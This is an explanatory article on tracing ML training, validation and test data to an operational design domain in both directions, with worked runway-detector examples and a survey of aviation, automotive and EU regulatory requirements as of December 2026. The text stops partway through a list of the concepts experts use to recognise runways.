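# Tracing training data to an operational design domain: showing coverage and removing undesirable data

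## What is being traced, and why in both directions

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which the designers of a system intend it to work. If the system learns from examples, the examples must cover those conditions. A landing aid that has to find runways at dusk, for instance, needs training pictures of runways at dusk. Bidirectional traceability between an ODD and a dataset means recording which data represent which conditions, in a form that an engineer can follow in either direction. The engineer can start from the conditions to find those that lack data, or from the data to find items that represent no condition in the domain and that the engineer may have to remove.

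Tracing training data to an operational design domain combines two older ideas, one from automotive engineers, who needed to state where a vehicle may drive itself, and one from software engineers, who needed to account for every piece of a safety-critical program.

### The domain and the component it describes

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from J3016, SAE International's standard that sorts driving automation into six levels. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, uses it for the operating conditions that a driving automation system, or one of its features, is designed for. These include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One example is a driverless truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only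 by day and on prescribed roads. The first edition, issued in January 2014, used "driving mode" instead, a term SAE now advises against as imprecise and too narrow.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the definition in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning so that "ODD" refers only to the conditions for the machine-learning (ML) constituent inside an AI-based system. It calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of their draft aviation standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), defines the ML constituent as one or more ML models plus the data processing they need to run, grouped so that assessors can treat them as a single entity. EASA's ODD is also more exact than the automotive one. It consists of parameters (measurable or nameable dimensions such as distance, light or precipitation), each with a range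 and a distribution, and accounts for cases where one parameter's range depends on another's value.

A domain can narrow as it passes from a whole aircraft to an ML constituent and then to the model. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) start from an aircraft's flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and airspeed. They give an ML constituent only the takeoff part of the envelope, with speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. They then suppose that too few takeoffs from below sea level have been recorded to train on, and restrict the model to altitudes of zero and up. The domain determines which data to collect, but a shortage of data can also narrow the domain.

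### Data items, and what a model takes from them

A data item is one element of a dataset, such as an image with its label and metadata. The label is the answer that the model should give. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses LARD, a dataset for detecting runways from an approaching aircraft. Each label in LARD gives the pixel coordinates of the runway's four corners. Metadata are further facts about the item. In LARD, the metadata for a synthetic image include the distance from the aircraft to the runway. That distance is unknown for images from real landing footage, so their metadata include the time left to landing instead. Tracing relies heavily on metadata because corner coordinates do not indicate whether an image shows dusk.

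Developers divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the validation set to tune settings that training doesn't change, such as the number of layers. (EASA also refers to validating requirements, which is an unrelated activity.) They use the test set, which should share no items with the other two, to measure the result. Developers have to trace each set separately because pooled figures can hide a condition that is missing from one of them. The model has to extrapolate to any condition missing from the training set, and developers can't measure its performance in any condition missing from the test set.

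The data matter this much because they partly replace a written specification. In conventional development, engineers refine a broad requirement into low-level requirements, which are precise enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that this refinement generally fails for the tasks that people give to neural networks. If engineers could break such a task into parts and write a rule for each, they would program the parts by hand. In computer vision, engineers tried this for decades, but networks that learned their own decomposition performed better. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore replace low-level requirements with the training data, the network's architecture, and the learning configuration, meaning the remaining settings that influence training, including the random seed. Their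 paper is a sketch without experiments, and the safety conference SAFECOMP rejected it in 2019. Four years later the same conference accepted the paper by Kaakai and colleagues, which starts from much the same premise, that a learned function's behaviour is inferred from data instead of specified and programmed.

A little notation makes the point concrete. In supervised learning, training looks for weights *w* that make the average penalty small:

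L(w) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is the *i*-th of N inputs, y_i its label, f_w(x_i) the model's output, and ℓ the penalty for the difference between output and label. The developer may have written "day and dusk" in the ODD, but dusk affects the average only through the training images that show it. If these make up 2% of the training set, they supply 2% of the terms in the average, and a model could fail on most of them and still score well overall.

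### How conventional software does it

A trace in ordinary software can be simple. In an example from Aravantinos and Diehl, a requirement has an identifier, and the programmer writes it in a comment directly above the function that fulfils the requirement. NASA's *SWE-052*, an entry in the agency's software engineering handbook, calls for managers of the more critical projects to maintain such links from higher-level requirements to software requirements, from there to design and code, and from the requirements to the tests that verify them.

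Following the links downwards, from requirement to code to test, shows whether anything is missing. If a requirement leads to no code, somebody probably forgot it, and if it leads to no test, nobody has checked it. Following the links upwards exposes code that no requirement accounts for, which adds complexity and more places for faults. NASA calls an element without a source an "orphan" and does not order its deletion. An orphan may point to an error in the code or a gap in the requirements, so the project team and the assurance staff discuss whether the element is necessary. If it is, they add the missing requirement.

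Such links are modest evidence, since a comment containing an identifier does not prove that the function meets the requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl describe traces as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument that at least makes people think about why a piece of code is there and gives an assessor a place to start looking.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Carrying the scheme over to learned components means putting operating conditions where the requirements were and data items where the code was.

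| | Conventional software | Learned component |
|---|---|---|
| States the demand | Requirement | Operating condition |
| Answers the demand | Code | Data items |
| Fault visible from the demand side | Requirement without code | Condition with too little data or none |
| Fault visible from the other side | Code without a requirement | Data item that represents no condition |
| Effect of removing one element | Local; a reviewer can read it off | Spread over the weights; retraining and testing reveal it |

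The last row matters most. A reviewer who doubts a line of code can read it, work out what depends on it, and predict what would happen without it, but nobody can do this with a training photograph. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise an average loss over every training item, so removing one photograph can shift every weight slightly, and no part of the finished network corresponds to that photograph. SAE International and EUROCAE cite the same contrast as one reason aviation needs a new standard. They note that engineers can trace source code to functional requirements but cannot directly trace the low-level design that a machine has learned.

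One could try to close the gap by linking each weight to the training items that influenced it most. In 2018, Aravantinos and Diehl thought this feasible but useless, since nobody could interpret the role of a single neuron. Tracing to an ODD does not depend on whether this is still true, because an engineer can tell from a photograph alone whether it shows a runway at dusk, before any training begins.

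A trace link shows less for data than for code. A link from a requirement to a function lets a reviewer inspect the function, but a link from "dusk" to 500 images shows only that 500 images of dusk exist, not that the model works at dusk. The number of linked items also matters more for data, because one function can fulfil a requirement completely, while one image hardly represents a condition. Surplus data, unlike surplus code, are not always a liability. In exceptional cases, EASA allows a constituent's ODD to have a wider range for some parameter than the system's own operational domain, because the extra range may improve the model's performance.

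It is also difficult to decide how finely to divide the conditions. Aravantinos and Diehl give the example of a requirement that a function shall recognise obstacles in an urban context. If all the images are urban, they all trace to that one requirement, and the links don't justify any particular image. Aravantinos and Diehl propose an intermediate description that splits "urban" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts, so that each image can link to something specific. When an ODD is made of parameters, the natural part is a cell, meaning one combination of parameter values or ranges, such as far, dusk and wet. The required cells are those that remain after engineers remove the impossible and excluded combinations.

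### Two questions put to the same links

A trace link is a recorded connection between a data item and the condition or cell it represents. C is the set of required cells, D is the dataset, and T is the set of links, each a pair (d, c) of an item and a cell.

Forward tracing goes from each condition to its data. For every cell c in C, the engineer collects the items linked to it and counts them. A cell with fewer items than the stated minimum is a gap.

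Backward tracing goes from each data item to a condition. For every item d in D, the engineer looks for a cell that the item represents, to explain why it is in the dataset. An item with no link to a required cell is untraced. It may lie outside the ODD, or its metadata may be missing or wrong.

Cappi and colleagues report that the aviation standard then in preparation included both purposes, covering the whole ODD and eliminating undesirable data. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe's doctoral research plan published in June 2026, presents a method for the same two purposes. Rabe describes the ODD as a set of scenarios and maps each scenario to the data points that instantiate it. The mapping is used to find scenarios that need more data and to remove data points that the domain does not need. Rabe says this will make datasets smaller with no loss of performance,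 but the plan lists the experiments that would test this on public driving datasets as next steps.

A small invented example shows why a developer needs both directions. Suppose that a runway detector has to work near and far, by day and at dusk, which makes four required cells, and that night is outside its ODD. The dataset holds 1,000 images:

- near, day: 500
- far, day: 300
- near, dusk: 150
- far, dusk: 0
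- night, at any distance: 50

Tracing forward, the developer finds data in three of the four required cells, or 75%, and learns that far-and-dusk is empty. This check misses the night images because no required cell leads to them. Tracing backward, the developer finds a cell for 950 of the 1,000 images, or 95%, and learns that the 50 night images belong to none. The empty cell goes unnoticed this time because no image leads to it. Deleting the night images raises the backward figure to 100% but leaves the forward figure at 75%. If the developer instead keeps them and adds 100 images of far runways at dusk, the forward figure reaches 100% while the backward figure stays below it.

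A developer can't find empty cells or untraced items from the list of links alone, because neither has a link. Finding empty cells requires comparing the links with a complete list of required cells, and finding untraced items requires comparing them with a complete list of data items. The ODD therefore has to exist as an explicit list of conditions before anyone can claim to have traced data to it.

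Both directions also assume that the metadata is correct. If a clock error labelled the 50 night images as dusk, and they all showed distant runways, they would fill the empty cell and both figures would rise to 100%, but the dataset would still contain no distant runway at dusk. EASA uses the term "inlier" for a data value that falls inside the ODD only because of an error in data management. Its example is a temperature recorded in degrees Fahrenheit instead of Celsius.

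### Provenance is a different record

"Traceability" has another established meaning in work on data, easily confused with the one used here. It can mean provenance, which covers where an item came from and what people or programs did to it. EASA defines the traceability of data in this sense, as the ability to track a data input through sampling, labelling, processing and decision-making. It expects a developer to be able to follow a dataset back to its source data, and each operation along the way to be reproducible. Aravantinos and Diehl consider the link between a dataset and its sources, such as the calibration of a sensor or the version of its driver software, essential but outside their subject.

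An item can pass one check and fail the other. A night image may have a complete record of its camera, flight and processing steps, yet fall outside the conditions for a detector meant for day and dusk. A video frame of unknown origin may show a distant runway at dusk, which the dataset lacks, but a developer may still have to reject it because nobody can confirm its label or time of day.

The two records do depend on each other at one point. The synthetic images in LARD carry a watermark, and Cappi and colleagues expect users to remove it by cropping 300 pixels from the top and bottom of each picture. The crop does not change the aircraft's distance from the runway, so links based on distance remain valid. It does change where the runway sits in the frame, so engineers need to recheck links based on position in the image, and they learn from the provenance record that the crop took place.

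## What standards and regulators ask a developer to show

None of the main aviation, road, rail or general rules in force in December 2026 requires a developer to trace both from data to ODD and from ODD to data. An unpublished aviation standard comes closest. Regulators in Europe and the United States mostly want to know whether the data cover the domain, and they disagree about how much the development process matters once there is a finished model to test.

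### The draft standard that names both directions

ED-324/ARP6983, which SAE International is writing with EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, explicitly requires two-way tracing. Cappi and colleagues report this from a draft circulating in 2024, which also requires a separate analysis of whether the datasets meet their data quality requirements (DQRs). A DQR is a checkable requirement on a dataset, such as label accuracy or completeness. The two activities overlap, since completeness is itself a DQR, but the trace links let an assessor see the items behind a completeness figure.

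The drafters allowed some relief for low-criticality applications, where they wanted developers to demonstrate high quality for at least the test set. If the same relief applies to tracing, a developer could remove undesirable items from the test set but leave them in the training data.

EUROCAE and SAE International have missed their June 2026 target for publishing ED-324. They were aiming for that date in August 2025, when they presented the seventh draft and were still working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited further comments until mid-September, and EUROCAE's annual report (2026) counted the standard among almost 150 under development. In December 2026, the working group's web page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December. It gives 30 June 2027 for the supporting information and the use cases, so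 developers will probably have the objectives for some months before they have official examples of how to meet them.

The committee also limits the first issue to supervised learning that ends before deployment, and to functions at level C and below. Aviation engineers set a function's level in a hazard assessment, according to the harm its failure could cause, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. Two-way tracing looks feasible at level C. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a case study at that level, the developers tagged their data files to link them in both directions with written data requirements.

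Publication will not make the standard binding either. It is an Aerospace Recommended Practice (ARP), a type of document that gains force when regulators accept it. Bezzecchi and colleagues cite the precedent of DO-178C, the standard for conventional airborne software, which both the American and European regulators recognise as a means of compliance. A developer who follows DO-178C knows that the evidence will be of a kind they accept. ED-324 does not have this recognition yet.

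### What EASA asks of each dataset

In the meantime, European applicants have Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. It can still take effect in a particular project if EASA refers to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that settles how an applicant will handle a certification question. Under most data objectives, EASA adds an "anticipated means of compliance" (MOC), a suggested way to meet the objective. Several of the provisions most closely related to tracing are MOCs rather than objectives.

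| Objective or MOC | What the developer does | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| DA-04 | Captures DQRs, including completeness and representativeness | All three |
| DM-01 | Collects data in accordance with the ODD and the DQRs | All three |
| MOC DM-07-1 | Reviews completeness against the requirements and the ODD | All three |
| MOC DM-07-2 | Verifies that the data follow the right distribution | All three |
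| MOC DM-07-4 | Traces datasets to their source data, including intermediate data | All three |
| MOC DM-08 | Verifies compliance with the data management requirements | All three |
| MOC DM-08 | Verifies coverage of the whole ODD | Test set only |
| MOC LM-16 | Verifies that the performance evaluation covers all pairs of ODD parameters | Test set |

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats part of this list as a sequence in which the developer records the representativeness requirement under DA-04, measures representativeness under DM-07-2, and gathers the evidence under DM-08.

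EASA's training-data demands are therefore real but weaker than its test-data demands. The developer has to review the training set for completeness, but only the test set has to cover the whole ODD. Take the runway detector for near and far distances, by day and at dusk. Suppose that the developer has 1,050 usable images, of which 100 show a distant runway at dusk, and puts all 100 into the test set:

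| Cell | Training and validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Near, day | 400 | 100 |
| Far, day | 240 | 60 |
| Near, dusk | 120 | 30 |
| Far, dusk | 0 | 100 |

The test set covers all four cells, as DM-08 requires, although the model was not trained on any images of a distant runway at dusk. A review under DM-07-1 should catch this gap, and if it doesn't, the test probably will. Had the developer put all 100 images into the training set instead, the cell would have gone untested. This is a good reason to check the test set most strictly for gaps, but it does not justify the items in the training set.

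EASA's Issue 02 does not explicitly require a developer to trace data items back to operating conditions. Under DA-03, the developer traces the parameters of the constituent's ODD to those of the wider operational domain. Under MOC DM-07-4, the developer traces datasets to source data, which shows provenance. A developer could show coverage with a count for each cell and never record why any particular image is in the dataset.

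Some of EASA's suggestions cover part of backward tracing. The MOC for DA-03 includes removing erroneous inliers, and defining outliers so that developers can detect and manage them. Under MOC DM-04, developers may keep outliers, cap their values or sometimes remove them, depending on the effect on the DQRs. EASA also wants robustness tests to include both out-of-distribution cases and edge cases within the ODD, so a developer who deleted every item from outside the ODD could lose data needed for later tests.

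When a developer buys a trained model, its training data can go unexamined. For these off-the-shelf models, EASA applies DA-04 only to the test set, and DM-01 to DM-05 to the test set that the buyer must prepare. DM-06, which calls for three separate data sets, does not apply. A developer who adapts an existing model with additional training must meet DM-01 to DM-07 again, but may be exempt from DM-05, which concerns the transformation of data into features. EASA also asks for an analysis of the original model's functions, including those the developer will not use, but this analysis is not an account of the model's training data.

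EASA suggests dividing the input space into cells and counting the data points in each, but it does not set a minimum count or otherwise say how much coverage is enough. Two applicants could therefore both satisfy the wording of DM-08 with very different amounts of data. Stefani and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, found no prescribed numerical thresholds for representativeness and proposed their own, which they describe as engineering guidance, not regulatory limits. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), also from the Center, identifies traceability between the operational domain, the ODD and the neural network as a remaining challenge under EASA's framework.

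### From guidance towards European law

Article 10 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act legally requires providers of high-risk AI systems to use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose. Providers must identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. If a provider builds a high-risk system without training a model, the requirements apply only to its test data.

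These demands resemble tracing in both directions. A provider has to check completeness by starting from the intended use and looking for missing data, and relevance by starting from the data and checking whether they fit that use. But the Act does not require an ODD divided into cells or a recorded link for each item, so a provider can argue that a whole dataset is complete and relevant without tracing each item.

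Article 10 also does not apply directly to most of the machines for which engineers write ODDs. The Act leaves AI safety components of aircraft, cars and trains largely to the laws of those sectors. It amends those laws so that future rules under them must take account of the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2, including Article 10. Article 108 makes this amendment for aviation.

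EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, presenting it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to Chapter III, Section 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA explains that organisations would have to define each system's operational domain and ensure that training, validation and test data all "accurately represent the conditions under which the system will operate". This is a clearer requirement for training data than the coverage check in DM-08.

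Much of the rest continues Issue 02. EASA's explanation includes traceability, independence between datasets, quality controls, labelling where necessary, and continuing verification. The agency would still limit how critical an AI system may be at first and forbid it from learning in operation. The explanation does not specify what developers must trace the data to. If EASA keeps the meaning it used in Issue 02, developers will have to record the data's provenance but not link each item to an operating condition.

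The larger change would be in legal force, but the NPA is still a proposal, and EASA plans a second proposal to connect the general specifications to existing aviation rules. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets, and whether the datasets were representative. None of the suggested questions is about linking a data item to a condition.

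EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) announced that this issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent, to the paper's scope. The announcement mentions no change to the data-management objectives. But these will be hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because a model that learns by trial and error generates its data during training, so the developer has no fixed training set to trace beforehand. The committee behind ED-324 has left reinforcement learning out of the standard's first issue and plans a separate gap analysis for mid-2027.

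### The American preference for the finished model

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no equivalent list of data objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, contrast EASA's "standards first" strategy with an American one that starts from applications. The FAA settles new questions case by case in issue papers, which record how an applicant will show compliance where existing guidance is insufficient.

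According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA objects that ED-324 emphasizes the development process rather than evaluation of what the developer deploys. In meetings with industry, the agency has described six characteristics of a trained model. Precision is how closely the outputs match the expected ones, and expected error is a statistical measure of the error in use. Level of confidence assesses how good an output is, and sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Intended behaviour is what the model does with inputs inside the ODD, and unintended behaviour is what it does with inputs outside it.

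Of the six characteristics, data completeness is the one that concerns tracing. The developer must cover the domain of valid input values with "modeling data", and the FAA's stated purpose for this is to define the model's intended behaviour. The requirement runs from the domain to the data. As reported, it does not distinguish between training and test data, and there is no corresponding requirement to trace data back to the domain. Applicants would turn the six characteristics into requirements for their system and then show that the deployed system meets them.

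Collins has taken one function through this process, called Recommended Cruise Level. It suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of a calculation that takes much more computing. Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a level D function whose advice the pilot is free to ignore. Collins submitted test results, a description of the network and its ODD, and an explanation of how it collected and curated the data and trained the network. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements. Cofer works for Collins, so this account comes partly from the applicant's side.

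The case shows that an American applicant still has to describe its data and training, even though the FAA is more interested in the result. It is of little help for networks that use cameras, because engineers cannot list the valid combinations of pixels for a runway at dusk. When a network replaces an existing calculation, they can list the valid range of each numerical input and, in principle, run the calculation to fill any gap in the data. EASA makes a similar distinction. It prefers real data for testing but allows data generated entirely by a high-fidelity model when the network replaces that model.

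The ED-324 committee denies neglecting performance. In their presentation to the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE called their approach "performance-based", with system-level requirements that guide performance, data quality and process together. The remaining disagreement is about what process evidence adds. Forward tracing of test data fits the FAA's view well, because a test result means little for conditions missing from the test set. Backward tracing of training data is harder to defend on that view, because it documents what went into the model. A regulator who judges only the finished model would want to see that removing the untraced items made a measurable difference.

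### Roads, railways and general guidance

Road-vehicle standards rely on scenarios and safety arguments. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, for example when a camera fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. Developers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, test the known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones. They must argue that their testing covers the relevant scenarios, but a scenario can be a test drive or a simulation with no link to any training image.

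ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which addresses AI in road vehicles, covers data in more detail. It defines a life cycle for datasets, from requirements through design and verification to maintenance, and includes completeness and representativeness among the properties to consider. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a step short of a full international standard. UL 4600, first published in 2020 for autonomous products, requires a developer who claims conformity to present a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. In it, the developer argues that the training and test data are acceptable. All three documents are voluntary unless a regulator, contract or customer requires them.

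AMLAS, the University of York's 2021 guidance on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, includes requirements for the completeness and relevance of data, which correspond roughly to the two directions of tracing. A dataset of German road signs, for example, would lack relevance if the vehicle were meant for British roads. The requirements apply to development data, internal test data and a separate verification set. Developers record how they generated the data and justify any departure from the requirements. However, a dataset can pass such a check for relevance as a whole while still containing a few hundred foreign signs.

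Railway engineers contributed to a more detailed proposal, *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020), which sets out a workflow for certified systems and applies it to recognizing train signals. One of its documents, the Dataset Definition Standard, was published in 2021 and gives recommendations for collecting data, annotating them and dividing them into training, validation and test sets. Despite its name, the standard is a proposal by researchers and engineers that nobody has to follow.

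The table compares the documents as of December 2026. "Data quality" means that developers must show properties of the dataset but do not have to link data items to operating conditions.

| Document | Tracing demanded | Data concerned | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983, as Cappi and colleagues report the draft | Both directions | Datasets generally; quality evidence for at least the test set at low criticality | Unpublished; voluntary until regulators recognise it |
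| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Forward, as coverage | Whole ODD for the test set; completeness review for all three sets | Guidance; EASA can invoke it in a project |
| NPA 2025-07, as EASA describes it in Halldale | Data quality | All three sets | Proposal |
| FAA characteristics, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report them | Forward, as coverage | "Modeling data", not divided by set | Case by case |
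| ISO 21448 | Forward, for test scenarios only | Verification and validation | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data quality | Training, validation and test data | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 | Data quality, within a safety case | Training and test data | Voluntary |
| AMLAS | Data quality, including relevance | Development, internal test and verification data | Guidance |
| Dataset Definition Standard | Data quality | All three sets | Proposal |
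| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Data quality | All three sets; test data only if no model is trained | Law, but indirect for aircraft, cars and trains |

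## Turning operating conditions into properties that data can be checked against

An engineer can't count the images that show mist until somebody has decided what makes an image misty. Terms such as "mist" and "on approach" are precise enough for pilots talking to each other, but a trace link needs a test that gives the same answer for a data item whoever applies it. Developers therefore have to replace each condition with a property they can check in the item or its metadata.

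### From a word to a measurement

Cappi and colleagues give the example of a designer who wants a landing aid to work between −5°C and 40°C, in mist or bright sun. The camera measures neither temperature nor mist, so for the ML constituent the designer might translate the weather into contrast and brightness, each with a range wide enough to cover all supported weather. The designer needs to justify this translation in writing, because a dirty lens or a pale runway on sand can also lower contrast.

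A parameter is either a quantity with a range, such as distance, or a category with a list of permitted values, such as road type. Categories often depend on an underlying measurement. ASAM (2025), an association that standardises data formats for carmakers, released a machine-readable format for ODDs called OpenODD in April 2025. In an earlier concept paper for OpenODD, ASAM separates a class such as rain from its metrics, such as droplet size, and requires units for everything except plain ratios. One example defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm per hour with droplets more than 1 mm across, so rain falling at 6 mm per hour in 0.8 mm droplets is not heavy. ASAM wants all definitions to be this precise, so that every situation can be classified as either inside or outside the domain.

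ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), also known as ISO 34503, likewise requires an objective measurement for every attribute. In the standard, a general attribute includes all the predefined kinds beneath it, so a developer who writes "rain" is claiming that the system can handle downpours and will need data that show them. If the system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm per hour, the ODD should give that limit.

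Nobody can read a rainfall rate such as 2.5 mm per hour off a photograph. The value has to come from a rain gauge or weather record for the same time and place, so the ODD determines what metadata to collect. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, by Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, extends this to conditions that the model never receives as an input, such as the weather in an image, which still belong in the ODD and in the dataset. Some conditions can't be checked against a single image. For example, ISO allows a manufacturer to set a boundary such as "up to two minutes of heavy rain", which an engineer can check only against a sequence of images with timestamps.

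### Formats for writing the domain down

ISO sorts attributes into three groups. Scenery elements stay in one place, although their state may change, as with traffic lights or a bridge that opens for ships. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Statements about these attributes can include something, exclude it or make it conditional. For instance, a vehicle's maximum speed may be 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is a guide to applying the standard, with more examples and more detail on the grammar of such statements. The 2020 edition was a British taxonomy that contributed to ISO's work.

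OpenODD puts this kind of description into a form that software can process. A developer can write an ODD in YAML (a plain-text data format), in a spreadsheet or in ASAM's language for driving scenarios, and convert it between the three.

ASAM's concept paper also describes two ways to treat attributes that an ODD doesn't mention. In permissive mode, the ODD includes everything in the underlying list of attributes that the author has not excluded, while in restrictive mode it includes only what the author has named. Suppose the list contains lane widths, but the author forgets to mention them. A permissive ODD then includes lanes 1.5 metres wide, which few cars could use, and forward tracing will report a gap for them. A restrictive ODD includes no lane widths, so backward tracing can't link any road image to a condition. Both results look absurd enough for someone to notice the omission.

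An attribute missing from the list itself is harder to notice. ASAM accepts that no list can be exhaustive and asks only that each ODD be complete relative to its list. If nobody has listed glare from a wet surface, the ODD has no cell for it, so tracing will not reveal that the data lack it.

Rabe points out that OpenODD does not address dataset management or dataset coverage. ASAM's concept paper envisaged data annotators who would estimate how much of an ODD their annotations cover, but the developer still has to write the query that compares the ODD with the metadata. ISO's standard also does not cover test procedures for the attributes or how the attributes are monitored.

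### From the system's domain to the constituent's

The road formats describe the surroundings of a whole vehicle. Under EASA's scheme, an aviation developer must also derive the ML constituent's ODD from the operational domain of the system around it. Werner and colleagues propose five steps: describe the intended operation, define the operational domain, break the system down into functions, define the constituent's ODD, and choose the model's architecture and inputs. They write both domains as tables modelled on ISO's, in which each row marks an attribute as included or excluded. The ODD table adds columns for the distribution of the values and the sensor that supplies them, as well as a fourth group of attributes for influences from the rest of the system, such as GPS error.

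Werner and colleagues' test case is PYCASX, an experimental collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress very large tables of advice. One component, VCAS, tells pilots when to climb or descend. PYCASX operates between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, but VCAS needs only the height difference between two aircraft, so they replace altitude with relative altitude. They calculate its range from other entries in the domain. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and VCAS covers at most the next 60 seconds. Two aircraft can therefore close a gap of at most 2 × 5,000 × 1 = 10,000 feet, so the ODD sets the range of relative altitude at −10,000 to 10,000 feet. A reviewer can recalculate this range, and anyone who later changes the permitted climb rate will know to revise it.

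Some attributes are left out of the ODD. For example, VCAS does not need to account for terrain because a separate system warns of it. Flight rules stay in the ODD because they affect how pilots fly, and therefore how the data are distributed.

If an ODD lacks an attribute, unwanted data can go undetected. Werner and colleagues compare their ODD for HCAS, the constituent that advises on turns, with one that the MLEAP research consortium defined for the same task. They count 16 attributes in their own and six in MLEAP's, which gives ranges for distances, angles, speeds and time but omits aircraft type. A helicopter encounter could therefore fit all six ranges and trace to a valid condition. Werner and colleagues' ODD admits only aeroplanes, so backward tracing would reveal that the helicopter data doesn't belong.

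The longer ODD also has weaknesses. Werner and colleagues follow earlier research in setting the pilot's reaction time to zero, and they assume no GPS error. Taken literally, these entries exclude every recording of a real pilot. Werner and colleagues also fill in the distribution column only for constants and expect to complete it after collecting the data. A developer who does this can't use the column to test whether the data are representative, because the data will match a distribution copied from them.

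Their table format also can't make one range depend on another. With ISO's speed limits, the table would list speeds up to 70 km/h and rain as separate entries, so an image taken at 60 km/h in the rain would count as inside the domain. Werner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave it to a future version.

### A landing described by six numbers

The LARD study by Cappi and colleagues traces one operational design domain to a set of images. It concerns a planned landing aid that works out an aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway in three stages. A network draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and a geometric calculation uses the corners to find the aircraft's position and orientation. The study deals with the data for the first stage.

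"On approach" becomes membership of what Cappi and colleagues call a generic landing approach cone. An aircraft is in the cone if six values are within their ranges:

| Parameter | Range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | Distance along the centreline to the aiming point, 300 metres beyond the start of the runway |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° | Steepness of the line to the aiming point |
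| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | Offset to the left or right of the centreline |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° | Heading relative to the runway |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | Nose angle relative to the horizontal |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | Bank relative to the horizontal |

Because the limits are angles, the permitted space narrows as the aircraft descends. At 3 nautical miles, or 5,556 metres, the aircraft may be up to 389 metres to either side of the centreline and at a height of 213 to 369 metres. At a tenth of that distance, these limits are a tenth as large. The generator provides all six values for a synthetic image, so checking the image takes six comparisons. An engineer can't check real footage this way, because its metadata lack the distance.

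### From aircraft position to image position

The detector receives only pixels, so the developers also need to know where these positions put the runway in the picture. They use the standard projection from computer vision:

s · (u, v, 1)ᵀ = K [R | t] X

X is the position of a runway corner in the world, written with a fourth coordinate of 1. The extrinsic matrix [R | t] uses the aircraft's location and attitude to convert X into a position relative to the camera. The intrinsic matrix K, which contains the focal length, converts this position into pixel coordinates u and v. The corner's depth in front of the camera is s.

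For example, in images from a hypothetical camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the near edge of a runway 45 metres wide is about 17 pixels across at 3 nautical miles before the aiming point and about 144 pixels across at half a nautical mile. Ten degrees of yaw moves a distant runway about 350 pixels sideways in the image and hardly changes its size. The limits of the cone therefore limit where the runway can appear in the image and how large it can be.

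The conversion is less reliable in reverse, because two different flight conditions can put the runway at the same position in the image. If an aircraft is 4° to one side of the centreline, the aiming point appears about 140 pixels off centre, but turning the nose 4° towards that point brings the runway back to the middle of the frame. An engineer who wants to trace items to the cone therefore needs the flight values as well as the labels.

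### What experts look for in the picture

Geometry doesn't capture everything that matters in an image of a runway. Cappi and colleagues asked what a person relies on to recognise one, and sorted the answers into four classes of concept:

- **Primary concepts** are essential. For a runway, they include its four-sided shape, its clear edge and its main markings, such as the number and the "piano", a row of stripes near the start.
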